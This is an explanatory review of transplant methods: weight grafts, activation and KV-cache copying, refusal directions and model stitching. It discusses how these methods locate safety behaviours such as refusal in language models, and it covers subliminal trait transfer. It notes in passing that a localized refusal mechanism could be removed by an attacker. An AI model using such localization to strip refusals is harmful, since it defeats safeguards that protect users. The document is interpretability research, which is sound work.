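# Transplanting components between neural networks to locate safety-relevant properties

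## What does it mean to move a part from one network to another?

To find out which part of a neural network a behaviour comes from, researchers copy a part of that network, such as a layer or a pattern of internal activity, into another network and check whether the second network then shows the behaviour. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, for example, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied only the feed-forward weights of a safety-trained language model into a near-identical model without that training. The second model had complied with all 100 harmful requests in the test, but with the new weights it refused 61 of them.

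A transplant is any replacement of weights or activations in one network, the recipient, with those from another, the donor. Weights are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. Safety-relevant properties include refusal, honesty and backdoors (behaviours planted in training that appear only when the input contains a trigger). If such a property were located in an identifiable part, developers could inspect that part or protect it from later changes, and an attacker could remove it.

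### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work uses transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding table holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vector for each token in the input.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the later steps that interpretability researchers now commonly use. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. At any depth, then, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the sum of everything that the layers so far have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for each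 possible next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The attention term is the sum of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another and has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can draw on, and how well the query matches each key determines how much attention that position gets. The value matrix determines what the head takes from those positions, and the output matrix determines how the result enters the residual stream. A transplant need not move all four matrices. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, replaced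 only a head's query and output weights, because in many current models several heads share the same keys and values.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting values (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Llama and Qwen models, the source of most of the evidence, add a third "gate" matrix, so moving one of their feed-forward layers means moving three matrices.

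### Training stages and matched pairs

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which gives the model general knowledge and skills. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Safety training is fine-tuning aimed at conduct such as declining harmful requests. It uses examples of good answers or people's preferences between answers. The donor in the opening case, RealSafe-R1-7B, is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B further trained on about 15,000 examples. Roughly 10,000 were direct harmful queries and 5,000 were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

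Two models form a matched pair if they share an architecture, differ in the behaviour under study, and either one comes from the other or both come from the same base model. Every matrix in the donor has a counterpart of the same shape in the recipient. Any difference in behaviour must come from the differences between those matrices, so researchers can limit their search to those differences.

The two models in a matched pair usually differ in more than the behaviour of interest. One pair in *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) is Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which differ in conversational style and general helpfulness as well as in refusal. Sun and colleagues state that they do not assume their two models differ only in the capability they study. The method also requires access to the weights, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.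 Zong and colleagues used pairs with 7 and 8 billion parameters and leave open whether the same layout holds at other sizes.

### Information or machinery?

A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes some information at a given layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) formally defines it as a matrix of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron in the layer. Two networks can produce similar outputs from different representations. But if their outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final output layer.

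Some information varies along a direction, a single vector in activation space. Projecting the residual stream onto a refusal direction gives a number that tracks the strength of the refusal signal, and adding or subtracting the vector makes refusal more or less likely. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only structure the model uses to represent refusal.

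A circuit is the set of heads, neurons and connections that computes a behaviour from the representations passing along those connections. One well-studied example is a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", they raise the score of "B".

Transplant studies test whether a behaviour transfers with a network's information (its activations) or its machinery (its weights). Suppose the donor refuses harmful requests and the recipient does not. If the recipient starts to refuse when it gets the donor's activations, with its own weights unchanged, refusal transfers with the information. The recipient already had the machinery for refusing but did not produce the representation that triggers it. If refusal appears only when the donor's trained weights do the computation, it transfers with the machinery. Sharma and Trivedi link the information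 view to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to that hypothesis, fine-tuning mostly moves representations into regions that the base model's machinery already treats differently.

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) swaps the KV cache between base and fine-tuned models. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that a transformer does not have to recompute them. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then had each base model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa. The habit of always answering in German transferred with the cache, and the fine-tuned model largely lost it when using the base model's cache. Extracting records into JSON did not transfer, which suggests that this behavior depends on the weights used during generation.

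Some cases fell between these two. On Llama, a habit of writing out reasoning steps appeared with either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights. On Qwen, bad conduct learned from harmful advice needed both when the copied cache left out the last token of the prompt. The training method matters too. Most of these results come from low-rank adaptation, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, response habits such as answering in German moved towards the pattern in which either the cache or the weights alone are enough. A result from one training run may therefore not hold for the same behaviour produced by another.

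### Five kinds of transplant

The methods differ in what they take from the donor, and a success means something different for each.

| Transplant | What moves | What stays | What a positive result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching | The donor's activations at one layer, usually through a stitching layer (a small trained map that translates them) | The recipient's later layers | The donor's representation contains what the later layers need, in a form that a simple map can translate |
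| Weight grafts and layer swaps | Chosen weights: single matrices, heads or whole layers | All other weights of the recipient | Those weights are enough to produce the behaviour in this recipient |
| Activation copying | The donor's activations on the same input, at chosen layers and positions | All the recipient's weights | The recipient already has machinery that turns this information into the behaviour |
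| Moving a direction | One vector, added to the recipient's residual stream | The recipient's weights and the rest of its activations | The behaviour varies along a line that both networks share, or that a map can align |
| Embedding transfer | The table of token vectors | The layers above it | The behaviour depends on the vectors with which tokens enter the network |

Stitching began as a way to compare image-recognition networks. It can join networks that don't derive from a common model, whereas grafts and plain activation copying normally need a matched pair.

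The rows can overlap. Sharma and Trivedi replace the recipient's whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position, and keep doing so while the model writes its answer. They point out that this is equivalent to running a network with the donor's layers up to that point and the recipient's layers after it, so the activation copy is also a layer swap. Copying one head's output at one position is not equivalent to a layer swap. The distinction between information and machinery is also blurred, because the donor's weights produce the activations that researchers copy. Activations at layer 15, for example, depend on the weights in layers 1 to 15. A successful copy shows that the recipient's later layers can use the activations, but not which earlier weights produced them.

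### Sufficiency, necessity and recovery

Researchers can run a transplant in two directions. A sufficiency test adds the donor's part to the recipient and checks whether the behaviour appears. A necessity test replaces the donor's part with the recipient's version and checks whether the behaviour disappears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why neither result implies the other. The paper discusses copying activations between two prompts in one model, but the same logic applies to two models.

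Suppose refusal needs two parts, one that detects harm and one that turns the detection into a refusal, and training changed both. Adding either part alone to the recipient does not produce refusal, so a sufficiency test on single parts finds neither. Resetting either one in the donor removes refusal, so a necessity test finds both. Now suppose training built two parts that can each produce refusal alone. Adding either to the recipient works, but resetting either in the donor changes nothing because the other still produces refusal. Real networks have such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of disabling one, so the component looked much less important than it was.

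Sharma and Trivedi found the asymmetry in matched pairs of base and fine-tuned models. When inserting base-model activations at some layer makes a fine-tuned model lose a behaviour, the relevant change from fine-tuning may lie in the layers up to that point, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the activations they receive. Only the reverse transplant, which tries to install the behaviour in the base model, can separate the two explanations. Some behaviours flipped at similar depths in both directions, but others needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

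The recovery fraction puts a number on the result:

recovery = (hybrid − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Each term is a score for the behaviour, and the hybrid is the recipient with the transplant in place. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the same normalisation for copying within one model, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. In the opening case, Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered, so the donor scored 100 and the recipient 0. The hybrid refused 61, which gives (61 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.61. Copying the attention weights instead produced 8 refusals, or 0.08. The donor therefore refused at least 31 prompts that neither hybrid refused. Those refusals depend on both groups of weights together, or on weights outside both, such as the embedding table. Because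 of the filtering, 0.61 describes only prompts on which the two models disagree, not harmful requests in general.

The score can be something other than a count. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which copies one layer's activations between a base model and its preference-tuned version, uses the difference in log-probability between an answer people preferred and one they rejected. Barez and colleagues warn that, whatever the score, the fraction becomes unstable when donor and recipient barely differ and can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A high fraction can also come from a small effect. In one of Loos and Eberle's tests, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, the base model never did, and the base model with the full copied cache did so 4.8% of the time. The fraction is 0.67, but the gap between the two models is only 7.2 percentage points.

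A crude change can also produce recovery. For example, a hybrid that refused everything would score 1 on harmful prompts, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In a necessity test, a model can lose the behaviour simply because the change broke it, so Sharma and Trivedi had a judge model mark empty, looping or garbled replies as degenerate, and left out any layer with fewer than 20 usable replies out of 100. For Llama-2-7B, the judge marked about half of all replies, pooled across layers, as degenerate.

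A matched random control tests whether any transplant of the same size would have worked as well. The researcher repeats the transplant with randomly chosen parts, equal in number and size, and compares the recovery. Barez and colleagues recommend this comparison for both sufficiency and necessity tests. Comparing feed-forward weights with attention weights is not a matched control, because the feed-forward layers in Qwen and Llama models of this size hold several times as many weights. Some of the gap between 0.61 and 0.08 could therefore reflect how much Zong and colleagues moved rather than what they moved.

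## Why can parts not be swapped between any two networks?

Weight grafts and activation copying normally need a matched pair, because two networks trained separately can compute the same function with their internal values arranged differently. This can happen even in two very small networks that each take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, compute two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, and combine them into one output.

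| Network | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ | 2h₁ − h₂ |
| B | h₁ = x₂, h₂ = x₁ | −h₁ + 2h₂ |

Networks A and B both compute 2x₁ − x₂, but their hidden layers hold the two inputs in opposite orders. On the input (3, 1), A has hidden values (3, 1) and outputs 6 − 1 = 5, while B has hidden values (1, 3) and outputs −1 + 6 = 5. If A's first layer feeds B's second layer, that layer receives (3, 1) instead of (1, 3) and outputs −3 + 2 = −1. Adding a map between the layers that swaps the two values restores the answer to 5. A's first layer contained all the information B's second layer needed, so we can't tell from the hybrid's failure what the transplanted layer contains.

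### Permutations and rotations

The swap is an example of a permutation, a reordering of hidden units. Suppose W₁ holds the weights going into a hidden layer and W₂ the weights coming out of it. For any permutation matrix P, the network with

W₁′ = PW₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

computes the same function, provided any bias terms are reordered too. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after it makes no difference, and Pᵀ then undoes P. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such rearrangements for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer. Which one a training run arrives at depends only on its random seed.

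*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes further ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. Feed-forward neurons can change places, and so can attention heads, because the layer adds their outputs. The whole residual stream can also be rotated. If an orthogonal matrix O (one that preserves lengths and angles) multiplies every vector in the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is adjusted to match, the output stays the same. This works because the layers normalise the stream and then read it through linear maps. Once the normalisation's scale factors are absorbed into neighbouring matrices, the normalisation depends only on the vector's length. A refusal direction v in the original network becomes Ov in the rotated one. Adding the original v to the rotated network's stream would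 push it in some unrelated direction.

The weights inside a single attention head can also change without affecting what the head computes. The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, so an invertible change to one cancels against the inverse change to the other. Llama and Qwen models restrict these changes by using rotary position encoding, which places a rotation between query and key that depends on the distance between the tokens. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that only rotating and rescaling fixed pairs of dimensions still cancels. For the value and output matrices, any invertible change still cancels. Moving a donor's query and output matrices while keeping the recipient's keys and values, as Sun and colleagues did, therefore makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates inside the head.

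### Networks with a common ancestor

Researchers can avoid this problem by using models that already share coordinates. To test whether two networks do, they average the weights in varying proportions, moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's, and measure the error along the way. The barrier is how far the error rises above the average error of the two networks, and two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected. Networks A and B fail this test. Halfway between them, both hidden values are (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both output weights are 0.5, so the input (3, 1) gives 2 instead of 5.

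Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an image classifier with the data in different random orders, then measured the error of networks whose weights lay between those of the two copies. When the copies shared only their random starting weights, this error rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. The rise disappeared when the copies also shared the first 3% of training for a ResNet-20, or the first 20% for a much larger ResNet-50. In the larger networks, the copies therefore had to share early training as well as starting weights.

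Fine-tuned language models share all of pretraining, and their weights usually change little afterwards. Low-rank adaptation limits the change further. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the adapted matrix as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ stays frozen, A and B are thin trained matrices, r is their rank and α sets the size of the update. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The frozen part keeps the original arrangement of units and directions, so a layer from one relative still receives vectors much like those it was trained on. Low rank does not guarantee a small change, however, since a large α or a high learning rate can make even a rank-1 update large.

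Related networks are often compatible, but not always. Ainsworth and colleagues cite both Wortsman and others, who improved accuracy by averaging many fine-tuned image models, and Juneja and others, who found fine-tuned models with a barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues tested whether long training causes such barriers by training copies of two small image classifiers for a full run after the split, however late the split came. The barriers did not change. The test does not show how far a language model can be fine-tuned before it stops being compatible with its base.

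A low barrier also does not show that a graft will work. Averaging mixes every matrix in the same proportion. A graft takes some matrices entirely from the donor and the rest from the recipient, so the hybrid does not lie on the line between the two models.

### Subliminal learning

Shared ancestry also affects what one model can learn from another's output. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same base model and never saw the instruction, yet it often named the animal as its favourite. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, training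 students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A small change Δ to those weights changes the network's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to weights. Suppose the teacher's weights are the starting weights plus Δ, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by minimising the squared difference. The student's first step goes in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that step with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the inputs are about. The argument doesn't apply to a student that starts from other weights,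 because its J is different.

The effect also appears in small image networks. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to classify handwritten digits, then trained a student only on three extra outputs that stood for no digit (recounted in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*). The student still classified more than half of the test digits correctly, against about 10% by chance. The theory covers a single training step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that the student's updates in the digit experiment stayed weakly aligned with the trait throughout training.

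Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such transfer is impossible because a shift in the numbers can lead a student to the trait only if the student's internal structure links the two as the teacher's does, and separate training runs do not produce the same links. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer between such models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used small base models and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The gains below are medians in percentage points, counting only students that beat every control.

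| Teacher and student share | Pythia-160M: students above every control | Pythia-160M: gain | OLMo-1B: students above every control | OLMo-1B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only (order for Pythia, corpus for OLMo) | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

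Transfer can work without shared starting weights, but it is much stronger when teacher and student share a pretrained model. In Pythia, most of this advantage disappears when the two start from the same weights but see the pretraining data in a different order. That fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that identical starting weights do not keep two networks compatible. In OLMo, sharing starting weights helped no more than sharing a corpus.

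The advantage also depends on what the student learns from. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every next token, instead of on sampled numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Teacher and student shared a vocabulary, so each probability referred to the same token in both, even if their internal coordinates differed. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, a preference for an animal passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one, but almost none of it transferred when the researchers removed the animals' names from the training signal.

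Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adaptation, since in their tests it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak to learning rates that were not tuned for each rank. With tuning, the effect weakened steadily as rank rose. Full fine-tuning could also produce it, but needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also found subliminal learning in fully fine-tuned Pythia models.

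In one test, Nief and colleagues transplanted activations between two related models. They copied feed-forward outputs from the first half of a student's layers into the model without the adapter, which was running under a different system prompt. The preference appeared when they copied at many token positions, though not at the last one before the answer. The unadapted model's later layers could therefore produce the preference from the student's activations.

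### Translating between separately trained networks

The other solution is to find the map between the two networks' coordinates. Ainsworth and colleagues looked for permutations, which reorder the units in each layer. They built on a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and others that most networks trained in the usual way would be linearly connected after a suitable permutation. Their fastest method uses only the weights and takes seconds to minutes. It goes through the layers in random order, reorders each layer's units to match the other network's weights as closely as possible while holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. For wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the loss barrier between the networks fell to zero. It did not reach zero at standard width, and on the much larger ImageNet collection it fell by 67%.

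Permutations leave much of the difference between two transformers in place. Theus and colleagues trained two six-layer versions of GPT-2 from scratch and measured the loss barrier between them. The barrier was 4.35 with plain averaging and 1.58 with learned permutations. Replacing the residual stream's permutation with a learned rotation reduced it to 0.41. Their initial estimate of that rotation, made from the weights, had angles spread almost evenly around the circle, so the two models' residual streams had no natural alignment. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) also found that allowing for rotations inside attention layers improved the merging of trained models.

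Larger tasks have proved harder. Tran and colleagues matched attention heads and feed-forward units in models whose layers they had fully reinitialised and retrained. They found connected models only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A better map may exist, since they could not prove that theirs was the best. A translation can also be fitted at a single layer rather than across the whole network. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) did this by joining separately trained image classifiers with one linear stitching layer.

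A translation can also carry importance scores instead of activations or weights. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which parts of a larger model form a circuit from the corresponding circuit in a smaller one. They scored every attention head and feed-forward layer in the small model for its importance to a task, then used a trained matrix to turn those scores into scores for the large model's parts. To train the matrix, they ran the large model on a corrupted prompt, restored each part's normal activation in proportion to its predicted score, and adjusted the matrix until the output resembled that on the normal prompt. A penalty discouraged restoring everything.

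They then keep only the top-scoring parts, at many cut-offs, and measure how much of the task behaviour remains. The result is the area under the curve of remaining behaviour against cut-off. The table gives averages over six tasks for predictions from Llama-3 1B to 3B.

| How the 3B model's parts were scored | Mean result |
|---|---|
| Random, untrained map | 0.25 |
| Fixed map between layers at similar depth | 0.25 |
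| Trained map with its outputs permuted | 0.27 |
| Trained map with the small model's scores scrambled | 0.30 |
| Trained map, tested on a task left out of its training | 0.44 |
| Importance measured directly in the 3B model | 0.38 |

The permuted and scrambled controls show that the map depends on which small-model part corresponds to which large-model part. Two details make the 0.44 less impressive. Four of the six left-out tasks were closely related to a training task. For example, the map tested on addition had been trained on subtraction. The direct method also scored only 0.26 and 0.25 on the two arithmetic tasks, about the same as the random map, so it is easy to beat on them.

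The method did much worse on other pairs. For a multiple-choice task, the best prediction from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B scored 0.30, compared with 1.07 for direct measurement. Shao and colleagues report this as 27.8% recovery, but the random map scored 0.25, which is 23% on the same scale. Subtracting the random score from both the prediction and the direct measurement leaves the trained map with about 6% recovery. From Llama-3 1B to 8B, the same correction lowers the reported 50% to about 34%.

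Making the map more flexible helped it fit its training tasks but made it worse at capturing a correspondence that holds across tasks. When Shao and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small nonlinear network in the 1B-to-3B test, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on training tasks but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on left-out tasks.

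## How does stitching work, and what does a successful stitch show?

Stitching joins the front of a donor f to the back of a recipient g through a stitching layer T. The stitched network is

h(x) = g₂(T(f₁(x)))

Here f₁ is the donor up to layer i and g₂ is the recipient after layer j. Both networks stay frozen, so training changes only T. Layers i and j are often at the same depth, but they don't have to be.

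T is usually an affine map, which multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. It acts the same way at every token position in a transformer and at every point of the activation grid in a convolutional image network.

### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

The first way, task-loss matching, trains T so that the whole hybrid gives the right answers. With L as the loss function and y as the correct answer for x, it minimises the average of

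L(g₂(T(f₁(x))), y)

The training signal passes back through the recipient's frozen layers to reach T. Direct matching ignores those layers and the labels. It fits T so that the translated activations resemble the ones the recipient produces on the same input. With g₁ as the recipient up to layer j, it minimises the average of

‖T(f₁(x)) − g₁(x)‖

Csiszárik and colleagues calculate in one step the matrix M that maps the donor's activations to the recipient's with the least squared error. If each row of A holds the donor's activations on one input, and the matching row of B holds the recipient's activations on the same input, then M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A.

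The two methods can produce different maps even in a tiny network. In the earlier pair that computes 2x₁ − x₂, A's hidden values are (x₁, x₂), B's are (x₂, x₁), and B's output is −h₁ + 2h₂. Direct matching from A to B recovers the swap. But the map from (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₁ − x₂/2) also has zero task loss, even though it discards one of the two dimensions. On the input (3, 1), it gives (0, 2.5) instead of B's own (1, 3), and B's last layer still correctly outputs 5.

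T has to be weak because a powerful map could solve the task itself and pass the recipient an answer in a form it can use. The hybrid would then succeed with almost any donor. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) checked that their stitching layers were weak enough by also stitching from an untrained network with random weights. Those hybrids did badly, especially at later layers. When the researchers instead retrained all of the recipient's remaining layers, the hybrid could do about as well with a random donor as with a trained one.

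### Early evidence that networks are interchangeable

Stitching layers first appeared in work by Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their recipient was AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet photographs. One donor had also learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of scenes), and one from both. AlexNet alone got 43% of test images wrong. With a donor's layers plugged in and no translation, the error was above 99%. A trained stitching layer brought it down to these levels:

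| Donor supplies layers up to | ImageNet donor | Places donor | Donor trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold a generic description of an image, while later ones are more specific to the training task.

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to measure how similar networks are. Their stitching penalty is the error of the hybrid minus the error of the unmodified recipient. Their results favoured the view that all successful networks end up with much the same internals over the view that each ends up with its own peculiar ones. Between networks that differed only in their random start and training sample, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. Replacing the front of a conventionally trained network with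 the front of one that had learned all but its last layer without labels gave a penalty of up to 5 points.

A stitch could also improve the recipient. Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, and accuracy rose. They took this as evidence that more data produces a better version of the same representation.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two fitting methods on three kinds of convolutional network, where the donor and recipient again differed only in their random initialization. In a ResNet-20, task-loss matching preserved almost all of the recipient's accuracy at most layers and 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did clearly worse, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. At those layers, the maps that best reproduced the recipient's activations were therefore not the ones that best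 preserved its accuracy.

### Stitches that work between unlike parts

These studies mostly joined layers at the same depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) took all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets (10 to 18 layers) that classified CIFAR-10 images, and joined every block of the first network to every block of the second. Each donor layer worked at nearly every recipient depth earlier than its own, measured as a proportion of each network's length. Activations from near the end of one network could therefore replace those near the start of another. If stitching measured similarity, each donor layer should have worked well at only one or two nearby depths. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so T was not simply learning the task.

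Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The recipient may need only information about the image's class, which late layers still contain. Or T may produce activations that lead to the right class but are unlike any the recipient normally computes. They tested the second explanation by measuring how far the task-loss activations lay from the recipient's own. The distances were usually larger than for a directly matched stitch, but not by enough to settle the question.

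Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for artificial activations. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then checked how often a layer's best match was the expected one, meaning the layer itself within one network or the layer at the same position in another. For comparison, they included centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no stitching. CKA compares the pattern of similarities between inputs at one layer with the pattern at another, and gives 1 when the patterns agree.

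| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

With task-loss matching, a transformer layer usually appeared more similar to some other layer of its own network than to itself. Every stitch started from the direct-matching solution, which did not have this problem, so training on the task loss caused it.

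Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the task-loss activations from the recipient's own, even when the hybrid classified images very well. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself, where the identity map would have worked as T. When directly matched stitches performed well, the detector could not distinguish their activations from normal ones.

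A stitch can also join networks that use different evidence. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to name handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to name the background colour while the digit varied. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which colour and digit always went together. At every layer they tried, the hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone.

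The colour network's activations might still have contained the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a donor on plain patches of colour, stitched it into a recipient trained on grey digits, and gave the hybrid only colour patches as input. The hybrid classified every patch's colour correctly, and the recipient's own accuracy on digits was 99%.

Stitching also worked when they replaced the donor with random numbers. They drew one random vector for each of ten classes, added noise to make thousands of copies, and fed these through T into a digit network. In an ImageNet classifier, a similar stitch scored 4–5% before the first two blocks, 97% before the third and 100% from the fourth on. The classifier itself scored 76% on photographs. Another stitch joined an ImageNet donor to a network trained to recognise ten bird species from their songs. Placed just before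 the final layer, it matched ten kinds of photograph to the ten species 88% of the time. The bird-song network scored 78% on actual songs.

Smith and colleagues think clustering explains most of this. If a donor puts each class in its own tight cluster, T only has to send each cluster to a region that the recipient already assigns to the desired class. If the ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten targets, whatever the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the random clusters noisy enough to overlap. They were also able to stitch a digit network to itself so that it labelled every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on. This was easiest at later layers. Clustering would also explain the late-to-early stitches, since the later layers of a classifier separate its classes well.

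The experiments that rule out leftover shape information differ from the way researchers normally use stitching to compare networks, because T learns a different task from the one the recipient learned. The first colour experiment follows the normal procedure but does not rule out leftover information. Together, these experiments still undermine the usual interpretation of a successful stitch. Success shows that the donor's activations contain distinctions that a simple map can put into a form the recipient's later layers can use. It does not show that the two networks represent the same thing, or that the recipient's own early layers compute what the donor's do.

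The improvements that Bansal and colleagues took as signs of a better representation are also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues found that accuracy could rise both when the digit network was stitched into the colour network and when the colour network was stitched into the digit network, even though the two representations cannot each be better than the other.

A failed stitch is not decisive either. Balogh and Jelasity regard failure under task-loss matching as good evidence that two layers are functionally different, since this method has so much freedom to succeed. But Smith and colleagues point out that training may have missed a map that exists. In one of their tests, a network trained on images with altered textures reached at most 49% accuracy when stitched into an ImageNet classifier that scored 76% alone. They suggest the donor's weak performance on its own task as a likely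 cause. Failure is therefore stronger evidence when the researchers have tried several starting points and know that the donor is competent.

### Stricter tests of similarity

Direct matching is the simplest remedy, because it penalises T for producing activations unlike the recipient's. But it identified corresponding transformer layers only 12% of the time, little better than guessing. It can also miss when two networks use different evidence, as Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) showed in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They added coloured pixels to CIFAR-10 images so that the colour indicated the class. A network trained on these images did barely better than chance on the ordinary ones. Yet it stitched well into the later layers of a normally trained network, whether T was fitted by task-loss or direct matching.

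Their solution is to test what each network ignores. For each training image, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it until the donor's activations at the stitching layer almost match those for the original, though the two images may look nothing alike. They fit T on these artificial images, using the recipient's own response to each one as the target, and then test the hybrid on ordinary images. If both networks rely on similar features, the recipient also responds similarly to the artificial image and the original, and T learns a useful translation. If they rely on different features, the targets bear little relation to the original images and the stitch fails.

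With this change, the network trained on coloured pixels quickly dropped to chance agreement with the normal one, while networks that differed only in their random start agreed much better. The new test also found mismatches between networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) and networks without that training, even on unaltered images. Ordinary stitching had suggested that these networks were similar.

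This approach requires the training target to include the recipient's response to the artificial image. If T learns from the true labels alone, that response is never used and the approach has no effect. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity to check their results against.

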